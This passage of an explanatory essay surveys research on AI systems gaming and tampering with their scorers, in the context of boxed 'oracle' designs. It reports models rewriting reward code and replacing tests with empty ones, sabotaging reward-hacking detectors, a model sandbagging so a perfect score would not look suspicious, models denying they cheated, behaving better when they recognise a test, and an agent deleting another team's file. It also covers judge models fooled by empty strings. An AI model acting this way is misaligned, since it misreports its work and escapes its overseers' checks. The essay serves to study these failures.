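| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Without audits, 320 sampled answers per run were enough to cut a model's accuracy from 30 percent to almost zero, while its reward rose to nearly the maximum. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, prevented this. A simpler correction that only made the audited errors less likely ended up slightly more accurate than the more elaborate one, at 98.4 percent with full audits and 96.1 percent with a quarter. The elaborate version's main advantage was reaching high accuracy sooner. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the audits, and less from how they are used.

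The failure was easy to produce in this experiment because the model had already learned to copy the hint, which appeared in every question. The experiment shows how fast training can spread a mistake the model has already learned, but not how often models discover one. Moya and colleagues cite a less artificial case from Helff and colleagues, in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After training, the models often just listed each example's label, and the scorer accepted this because it checked only the labels.

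The audits in the digit task also took no effort and were always correct, because the researchers had the full solution. People who ask an oracle a question because they can't answer it themselves may have nothing to check its answer against, and accepted answers to such questions are the least reliable even before auditing.

### Errors in the tests of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of how well models write software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the code and a description of a fault to repair. The scorer then runs tests the model hasn't seen, some to check that the fault is gone and others to check that everything else still works. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers helped check the problems, with three people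 reviewing each one. Epoch AI still estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the problems.

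Most of these tests were too narrow. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model can repair the fault perfectly and still fail because it used another name. Other tests were too wide. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three, so a model that fixes only the described fault still fails.

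OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard, so we can't apply the 59.4 percent to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, 82 of the 500, or about 16 percent, are faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left about 95 problems unsolved. Faulty problems could therefore account for much of the gap between the best models and a perfect score.

High scores had become unreliable too, because models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce details of at least some problems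 or repairs from memory. The models hadn't interfered with the tests, and the tests ran correctly on the submitted code, but passing them no longer showed that a model could repair a fault it had never seen. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The tests also let through work that people would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed repairs that had passed and would have rejected many of them. Not all of these were wrong, since a maintainer may reject a working repair because of its style, but a model trained on the tests would have earned full reward for repairs the project did not want.

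### Can a program decide whether another program is harmful?

Better tests might have fixed many of these faults. But Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no scorer can be good enough to determine whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program called *Harm* could always correctly decide whether another program will harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if *T* stops. We could therefore use *Harm* to decide whether any program stops on any input, which Turing proved impossible, so *Harm* can't exist.

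In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) explains that a scorer can confirm that a program breaks a rule by running it until it does, but can't confirm in general that a program never will. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

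With a time limit, the scorer can answer the question by running the program in a sandbox for the whole period. No shortcut always works, because a program can run the scorer on its own code and then do the opposite, which makes the verdict wrong if it arrives before time runs out.

Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6 percent of them performed a forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. This is reassuring for ordinary software but much less so for a boxed AI, which might write programs specifically to get past the scorer.

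The proof rules out a scorer that judges every possible program correctly. A scorer can avoid this limit by rejecting any program it can't confirm is safe, but it will then reject some safe programs too. It can accept only programs with a simple, recognisable form, or only those that come with a proof it can check, although the formal statement being proved may differ from what its author meant. Alfonseca and colleagues agree that such methods work for restricted kinds of program, but think a superintelligent machine would be of little use under those restrictions.

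The proof hardly applies to narrow questions. A scorer that compares a forecast of 6 with a reported profit of 8 doesn't have to predict what any program will do, and it always finishes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make a similar point about any AI that is certain to stop and give an answer. A judge function can check each answer and replace the ones it rejects with a harmless default. They add that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge function. Subtraction can show that a forecast was accurate, but not whether it was safe for people to read.

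## Do trained language models tamper with their scorers in experiments?

In experiments, language models have rewritten their own reward code, replaced the tests used to judge their work and searched for the scoring script. In some of these experiments, researchers had first taught the model to cheat, so the results show what a model can learn but are weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. Experiments that gave the model only an opportunity to tamper are better evidence about an oracle that nobody has encouraged to do so.

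### Tampering learned from smaller cheats

The best-known early experiment is by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained an Anthropic language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first task, the model earned reward by agreeing with a user's political opinions. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. The researchers then tested the model on a task they hadn't trained it on, which gave it access to a mock-up of the code that calculated its reward.

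The model rewrote the reward code in its own favour in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. In seven of those trials, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining the first model not to cheat on the early tasks made it tamper less often, but didn't stop it entirely.

The researchers rewarded the smaller cheats and left the reward code within reach, so we can't treat 0.14 percent as the rate for an ordinary model. But nobody taught the model to tamper with that code. A low rate is also less reassuring in training than in a test, because if one attempt in 700 succeeds and earns the maximum reward, reinforcement learning will make such attempts more common.

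Anthropic's study *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real training. It used coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that the researchers knew a model could exploit. They told the model about the exploits beforehand, either in documents added to its training data or in the prompt. One exploit makes the test program quit early and report success, so the scorer records a pass although no test has finished. As expected, the model learned to use these exploits.

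The model also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. A company that used such a model to build scorers for later models might get bad scorers. Ordinary safety training on chat questions made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted more independently.

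When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent, though the model still exploited the scorer almost every time. A likely explanation is that cheating teaches a model to break rules more generally only when the cheating goes against its instructions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, caution that this method can still have undesirable side effects.

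### Models that can edit their own tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. An attempt earned a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so. A wrong solution could therefore earn the same 3.5 as a correct one if the model made the tests always pass.

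Both models went through the same three phases in each of five repetitions. For about the first 10 training steps, the models replaced the test function in many attempts, but the new tests contained real checks that their own code failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. Then they went back to replacing the tests, this time with statements that printed a message and checked nothing. From then on, they tampered successfully in most attempts.

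Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the model may not have been trying to cheat. Language models often add tests to code they write, and a model trying to cheat would hardly choose tests that its own code fails. If so, training turned a harmless habit into tampering, because empty tests brought more reward than real ones.

The models returned to tampering because honest work brought so little reward. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them and never returned to tampering, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did. In another test, they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, and the lower they set the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering. This agrees with the earlier calculation for the counterfactual oracle, where tampering has the higher expected score if its chance of success exceeds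 the expected score of an honest answer. Once a model has learned to write empty tests, tampering succeeds nearly every time, so its expected score is higher on any problem the model can't reliably solve.

Wu and Tang also looked for signs of tampering inside the models. They collected pairs of sentences about everyday subjects that differed only in whether they described taking an illegitimate shortcut, and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. A randomly chosen tampering attempt shows more of this "shortcut" pattern than a randomly chosen attempt without tampering 97 percent of the time. Patterns for unrelated properties such as wordiness did little better than chance, at 51 to 57 percent. Patterns for deception and awareness of being tested also tracked tampering less closely than the shortcut pattern did. Wu and Tang conclude that these models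 treat tampering as an easy way out more than as a plan to deceive the scorer.

The researchers acknowledge that developers don't normally let a model overwrite its tests, and that removing the permission would be simpler than changing the model. Their experiment shows what can happen when developers grant that permission by mistake. Two small models found the exploit within about 25 training steps, with nobody pointing them to it.

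### The gridworlds with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text games that language models could play. They first tested four models without training them on the games. For each game, they compared the observed reward with a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. The prompt showed the grid and the possible moves but didn't explain the goal or the reward.

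The tomato-watering game comes closest to tampering, because it includes a bucket that falsifies what the agent observes. GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, so it gained something from false observations. But the highest possible observed reward is about 55, so it probably spent little time on the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures, so it gained nothing from the bucket. Nobody had told the models to water tomatoes, so GPT-5-mini may have stepped on the bucket without knowing that this was cheating.

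Some of the other failures look more like confusion. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one rewarded cell instead of completing laps. This supposed exploit earned an observed reward of 9.43, less than the 24.07 Qwen3-235B-Thinking got by sailing round the course as intended. In another game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking appeared not to resist being switched off because it had mistaken the cell that stops it for an object to collect. In a third game, where a supervisor is sometimes absent, all four models took a dangerous shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't waiting until nobody was watching.

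Part of the problem is that the model doesn't know the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.06 to 21.96. That is still less than half the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without that instruction.

The training results are easier to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to increase the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were already good enough to find a strategy that raised the observed reward, and they settled on it before finding the safe one. Larger models did the same, and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't help. The games are therefore better evidence that training leads models to exploit a flawed reward than that untrained models look for flaws.

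### Does training teach models to follow the scorer?

A model that seeks a high score will behave the same as one that tries to do its task, as long as the scorer rewards the task. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the scorer rewards, so they changed that belief and observed whether the behaviour changed too.

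They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic scorer prefers one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, which leaves the model nothing to imitate. Both copies then write programs for tasks that don't mention these preferences. The researchers calculate

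Δ = log(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)),

where *R*₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the scorer likes it and the leadership doesn't, and *R*₂ is how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. If Δ is positive, the model sides with the scorer.

The documents have to describe two authorities with conflicting wishes. Otherwise, a model may guess one authority's wishes from the other's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style.

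Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. This training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the scorer, whether the other authority was the users, the leadership or EU law. When the scorer wasn't involved in the conflict, the model's choices changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

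The researchers then studied honesty instead of programming style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise after reading each set of documents.

| Stage of training | Believes the scorer rewards finishing the task | Believes the scorer rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
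| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the scorer rewarded finished tasks, so learning this didn't make it less honest. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe the scorer rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

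The written reasoning of these models supports this result. On tests for reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 discussed the scorer in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, and their final action was aimed at the scorer in 39 to 42 percent. They looked for or opened the scorer's code in up to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues describe similar behaviour that Anthropic found in its own models. An early Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reading a model's reasoning doesn't catch everything, though. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a scorer in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one.

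Training a model to tamper also makes it more reward-seeking in general. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. This training raised the average shift towards the scorer's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents did not mention editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

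The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The thousands of false documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The researchers had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, the documents might be at fault. A model that writes code in the style that earns a higher score also hasn't tampered with the scorer. The experiment supports the view that training can make a model care about its score, but it can't show whether the model values the score as an end in itself or seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

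A reward-seeking model is closer to what the counterfactual oracle design assumes, because such an oracle is supposed to answer honestly to get a high score from the scorer. But a reward-seeking model will also exploit any weakness it finds in the scorer.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Most of these experiments study one model at a time, but Vaid (2026) studied groups of agents that could see one another's work in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. He ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, and published his analysis plan in advance.

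When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the group's shared record was still empty and they had not seen any other agent cheat. The instruction implies that only the tests matter, but it doesn't suggest cheating. If each agent in a group of five had an independent 33 percent chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in the first round about 86 percent of the time.

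Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing an example. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. In experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, most agents still copied one marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated anyway.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

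Rejecting a cheating answer is therefore not enough if other agents can still read it. Designers who run several oracles should keep rejected answers out of any record the oracles share. The counterfactual oracle already hides erased answers from people, and Vaid's results are a reason to hide them from other AIs too.

### Current cheating rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. The table gives a selection of the results, each averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

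| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than reward tampering, because Gray Swan also counts runs in which an agent crosses a boundary or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one such run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The rates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between models mean little, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large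 to be chance.

A model's rate depends heavily on the tasks. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have equal rates in Gray Swan's results. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) reports rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, which was still in development. We can't infer from either set of results how often an oracle built from one of these models would attack its scorer.

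It is also hard to count how often models cheat. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both human inspectors and judge models can be unreliable at this, and instead builds known loopholes into tasks so that a program can tell whether an agent used one. Asking models whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models AISI caught cheating on cybersecurity tasks wouldn't admit it when asked.

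Peralice nearly missed some of Fable 5.2's cheating because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. Judge models had flagged several of the solutions, but peralice first assumed that the judges were wrong. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the code differed from those in the descriptions, and that the difference mattered.

### What happens when a model recognises the test

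A low cheating rate may mean that the model is honest, or that it recognised the test. In November 2026, peralice took a trap task, which gives the model an obvious chance to cheat, and added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the added line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

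The 34 percent may itself be too low, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised the trap in some runs without the extra line. Let *w* be the share of runs in which it did, *c* its cheating rate when it doesn't suspect a test, and *k* its rate when it does. The measured rate is then

*m* = (1 − *w*)*c* + *wk*.

Suppose *k* is 7 percent, the rate in the runs with the extra line. If the model never recognised the trap by itself, *c* is the measured 34 percent. If it recognised the trap in 40 percent of runs (*w* = 0.4), *c* is (34 − 0.4 × 7)/0.6, or 52 percent. That would put the model close to Fable 5.1, and much of the apparent improvement between the two models would come from better recognition of tests. Nobody has measured *w* for this task, so this is only a possibility.

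The same formula applies to Gray Swan's figures. A measured rate of 4 percent could come from a model that cheats in 4 percent of all its work, or from one that never cheats in the 80 percent of runs where it suspects a test but cheats in 20 percent of the rest. The two models would behave very differently in an oracle design once they were confident that nobody was testing them.

Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The comparison uses one artificial task, and a model may respond differently to an explicit announcement than to its own private suspicion. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer, by doing much of its work outside the part the scorer measured. Peralice had the impression that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scorers about as often as Opus 5.5 does. A model that recognises traps may therefore look much better on a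 benchmark made of traps than in ordinary use.

Anthropic's own checks suggest that its models often recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a close relative of Fable 5.2. A judge model with access to the system's internal activity found that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers don't know whether to adjust the other results up or down.

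Højmark and colleagues ran into the same problem when they stated the scorer's preferences directly in a prompt. One model decided that the stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another chose what users wanted because it thought the scorer would reward that, so it looked loyal to users when it was seeking reward. This is partly why they taught the preferences through documents, where a model is less likely to suspect a test. They doubt this will keep working if more capable models learn to notice that someone has changed their beliefs.

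### How artificial is the evidence?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues judged the quality of 19 studies on whether people might lose control of AI systems. Three reviewers checked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They called a study's evidence "speculative" if the study seriously failed any of these checks, and weak if they mostly had reservations.

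The reviewers rate the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which is a judgement of its quality rather than an estimate of probability. They cite in its favour two independent studies with similar results, including a progression from simple cheating to reward tampering that standard countermeasures didn't stop. But tampering was rare, and nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold in real use. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results over studies that found nothing.

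The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and part of it is already out of date. It calls the evidence that models understand their own situation "weakly implausible", which is hard to reconcile with how Fable 5.2 reacted to one line about a benchmark. Cheating without encouragement is also better documented now, for example in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The complaint about artificial settings still applies to much of the later work, though to varying degrees.

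| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What the models did without being told to |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Rewards for smaller cheats, access to reward code | Rewrote the reward code, rarely |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Descriptions of exploits, tasks that allowed them | Sabotaged software for detecting reward hacking |
| Wu and Tang | Permission to overwrite tests, problems that were too hard | Replaced the tests with empty ones |
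| Çağatan and Zhao | Games with a flawed reward and no stated goal | Gained some false reward, perhaps by accident |
| Højmark and colleagues | False beliefs about what the scorer rewards | Broke promises or kept them according to those beliefs |
| Vaid | A hint that only visible tests count, examples of cheating | Cheated in the first round, then copied one another |

More realistic experiments would help, but Uuk and colleagues think they may be impossible to run responsibly for the most dangerous behaviours. To test whether a highly capable oracle would attack the scorer that guards its box, researchers would have to give it a real scorer and a real chance of success, and a successful attack would cause the accident that the box was meant to prevent.

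## Can one model reliably score another?

Most of the experiments so far used tests or short programs as scorers. These work for code and profit forecasts, but people also want an oracle to explain a disease or draft a research paper, and no simple formula separates a good explanation from a bad one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of such an answer depends on several things, including accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety.

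A scoring program can make mistakes even when a question has one right answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) examines three programs that compare a model's answer to a maths problem with a stored solution. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were right, but on one difficult set of problems they accepted as few as 78 percent of the right answers. For example, a rigid program with 0.5 as its stored solution might reject "one half". The problem grows as models improve, because these programs often misjudge answers to the complex questions that only strong models can solve. Designers often use another model as the scorer instead, because it can recognise the same idea in different words.

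### Reward models and judge models

A reward model is usually a language model that designers have adapted to output a number instead of text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the standard training method. The training data consist of pairs of answers, with a note of which one people preferred. If the model gives the preferred answer a score of *r*⁺ and the other a score of *r*⁻, its loss is

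−ln σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives it an 88 percent chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true, so the model learns whatever features distinguish the answers people liked.

Small design choices affect which features a reward model learns. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same data with the same loss. One calculates its score from the language model's internal representation of the answer, and the other from how likely the language model is to produce those exact words. The second kind relied more on superficial wording and usually did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers.

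They also found that a scorer can recognise solutions it can't produce. They trained a small model to pick out routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It chose the valid route in 99.3 percent of test pairs but couldn't generate any itself. This is mildly encouraging for using a weak scorer to judge a strong oracle, although a valid route is unusually easy to check.

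A general language model can serve as a judge without special training. Designers give it written instructions, the question and the answer to be scored, and sometimes a correct answer for reference or a second answer for comparison. They may also supply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the judge finds that an answer meets only the first two, the reward is 0.8.

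This convenience creates a security risk. Unlike a scorer that only subtracts numbers, a judge model reads the answer as text, and that text may contain instructions about what verdict to give. Such an attack is on the border between reward gaming and tampering, because the answer influences the scorer's behavior without changing its code.

### How often judges agree with people

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It matched the experts 84.9 percent of the time, but its κ was only 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of this difference, because 84.9 percent agreement on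 two equally likely verdicts would give a κ of about 0.70. The percentage also leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, which may account for much of the rest.

A judge that does well on one kind of question may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers. A consistent judge can also be biased. Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated its verdicts when asked again, but it favoured one position in the prompt about 69 percent of the time, even though every pair of answers appeared in both orders. Some older faults have become less severe, and none of the 21 judges showed more than a tiny preference for longer answers.

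Designers might hope to cancel out individual errors with a panel of judges. This works less well than the number of judges suggests, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.44 between the errors of six frontier judges on one benchmark. With *n* judges and an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

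*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which here is 6/3.2, or 1.9. Adding five weaker judges with openly available weights raised this to 3.8, because their errors were less similar to those of the frontier models.

### Judges that accept empty answers

These tests used ordinary answers, whereas an oracle in training may produce whatever scores well. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed this risk with a "null model" that returned the same text for every question. The null model achieved an 86.5 percent win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark that uses a model as judge, even after a correction for answer length. It also reached top-ranked scores on two other benchmarks.

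A judge model can be fooled even when it is given the right answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model they were training had stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution. The judge marked these phrases as correct, although it had the correct answer to compare them with.

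They then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten such strings, some of them just a punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these strings and how closely each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst case | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
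| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

A judge could agree well with people without being robust. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with people more often than the 7-billion-parameter one but accepted five times as many empty answers.

Zhao and colleagues built the retrained judge by training the smaller Qwen model on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence and marked as wrong. Most of the improvement came from training the model specifically as a judge. An earlier model, trained from the same starting point on the 160,000 graded answers alone, accepted only 1.1 percent of the test strings. None of the ten strings appeared in the training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden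 phrases, though the test covered only this family of tricks.

Simpler remedies had mixed results. When the smaller Qwen model reasoned before each verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts, its acceptance rate on school arithmetic rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the two answers, cut the larger model's acceptance rate on the same arithmetic from 87.6 percent to zero, but on general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

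### Which flaws does training find?

A flaw in a judge does little harm in training if the model never produces the answer that exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore calculate an empty answer's "exposure" by multiplying how often the model produces it by how often the judge accepts it. For example, if a model writes 256 answers per training step, 2 percent of them are the same empty answer, and the judge accepts half of those, that answer is rewarded about 2.6 times per step.

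In one experiment, a small model was trained on maths problems with a judge as its only source of reward. In the 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first string it exploited always had the highest exposure, but had the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge that was 97.9 percent accurate on ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it was built from was exploited in one.

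The model exploited judges only on hard problems. In these runs GRPO compared eight answers at a time. If a share *q* of them earn a reward, each rewarded answer receives a weight of

√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

The vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20 percent of answers on hard problems and about 64 percent on easy ones, which gave an accepted answer a weight of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An empty answer that the judge happens to accept therefore changes the model far more when honest answers rarely succeed. This is a concrete example of the oracle's stronger incentive to tamper on hard questions.

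Blocking one flaw gave little protection. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the string the model had exploited first, and the model switched to a different string after a delay of only 10 or 20 training steps. One small judge, built to check answers, accepted any given string on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and no model learned to exploit it. Newer general models weren't consistently safe. Of two Qwen models from 2026, one accepted one string on 84.7 percent of problems, while the other accepted any given string on at most 1.5 percent.

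The researchers had to teach the model the empty answers first. Without this, it produced them only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and the control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. So the experiment is better evidence about which flaw a model will exploit than about how often exploitation starts on its own.

### Training on rubrics and critiques

Models can also exploit judges with answers that look respectable. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judging its answers against a rubric. At regular intervals, they calculated what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models.

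| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained model's answers, the weaker judge wrongly accepted about two to four times as many criteria as the stronger one. During training, that ratio grew to about seven. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that stayed on topic without making the required point. The true error rates may be higher, because the panel's members probably miss some of the same errors, and an error counted only if every member agreed on it.

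Even with the stronger judge, the model gamed the reward in a way that a perfect reading of the rubric wouldn't prevent. Frontier judges preferred the trained model's answers only when they had the rubric, and otherwise preferred those from before training. The model had learned to include more of what the rubric required, while its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

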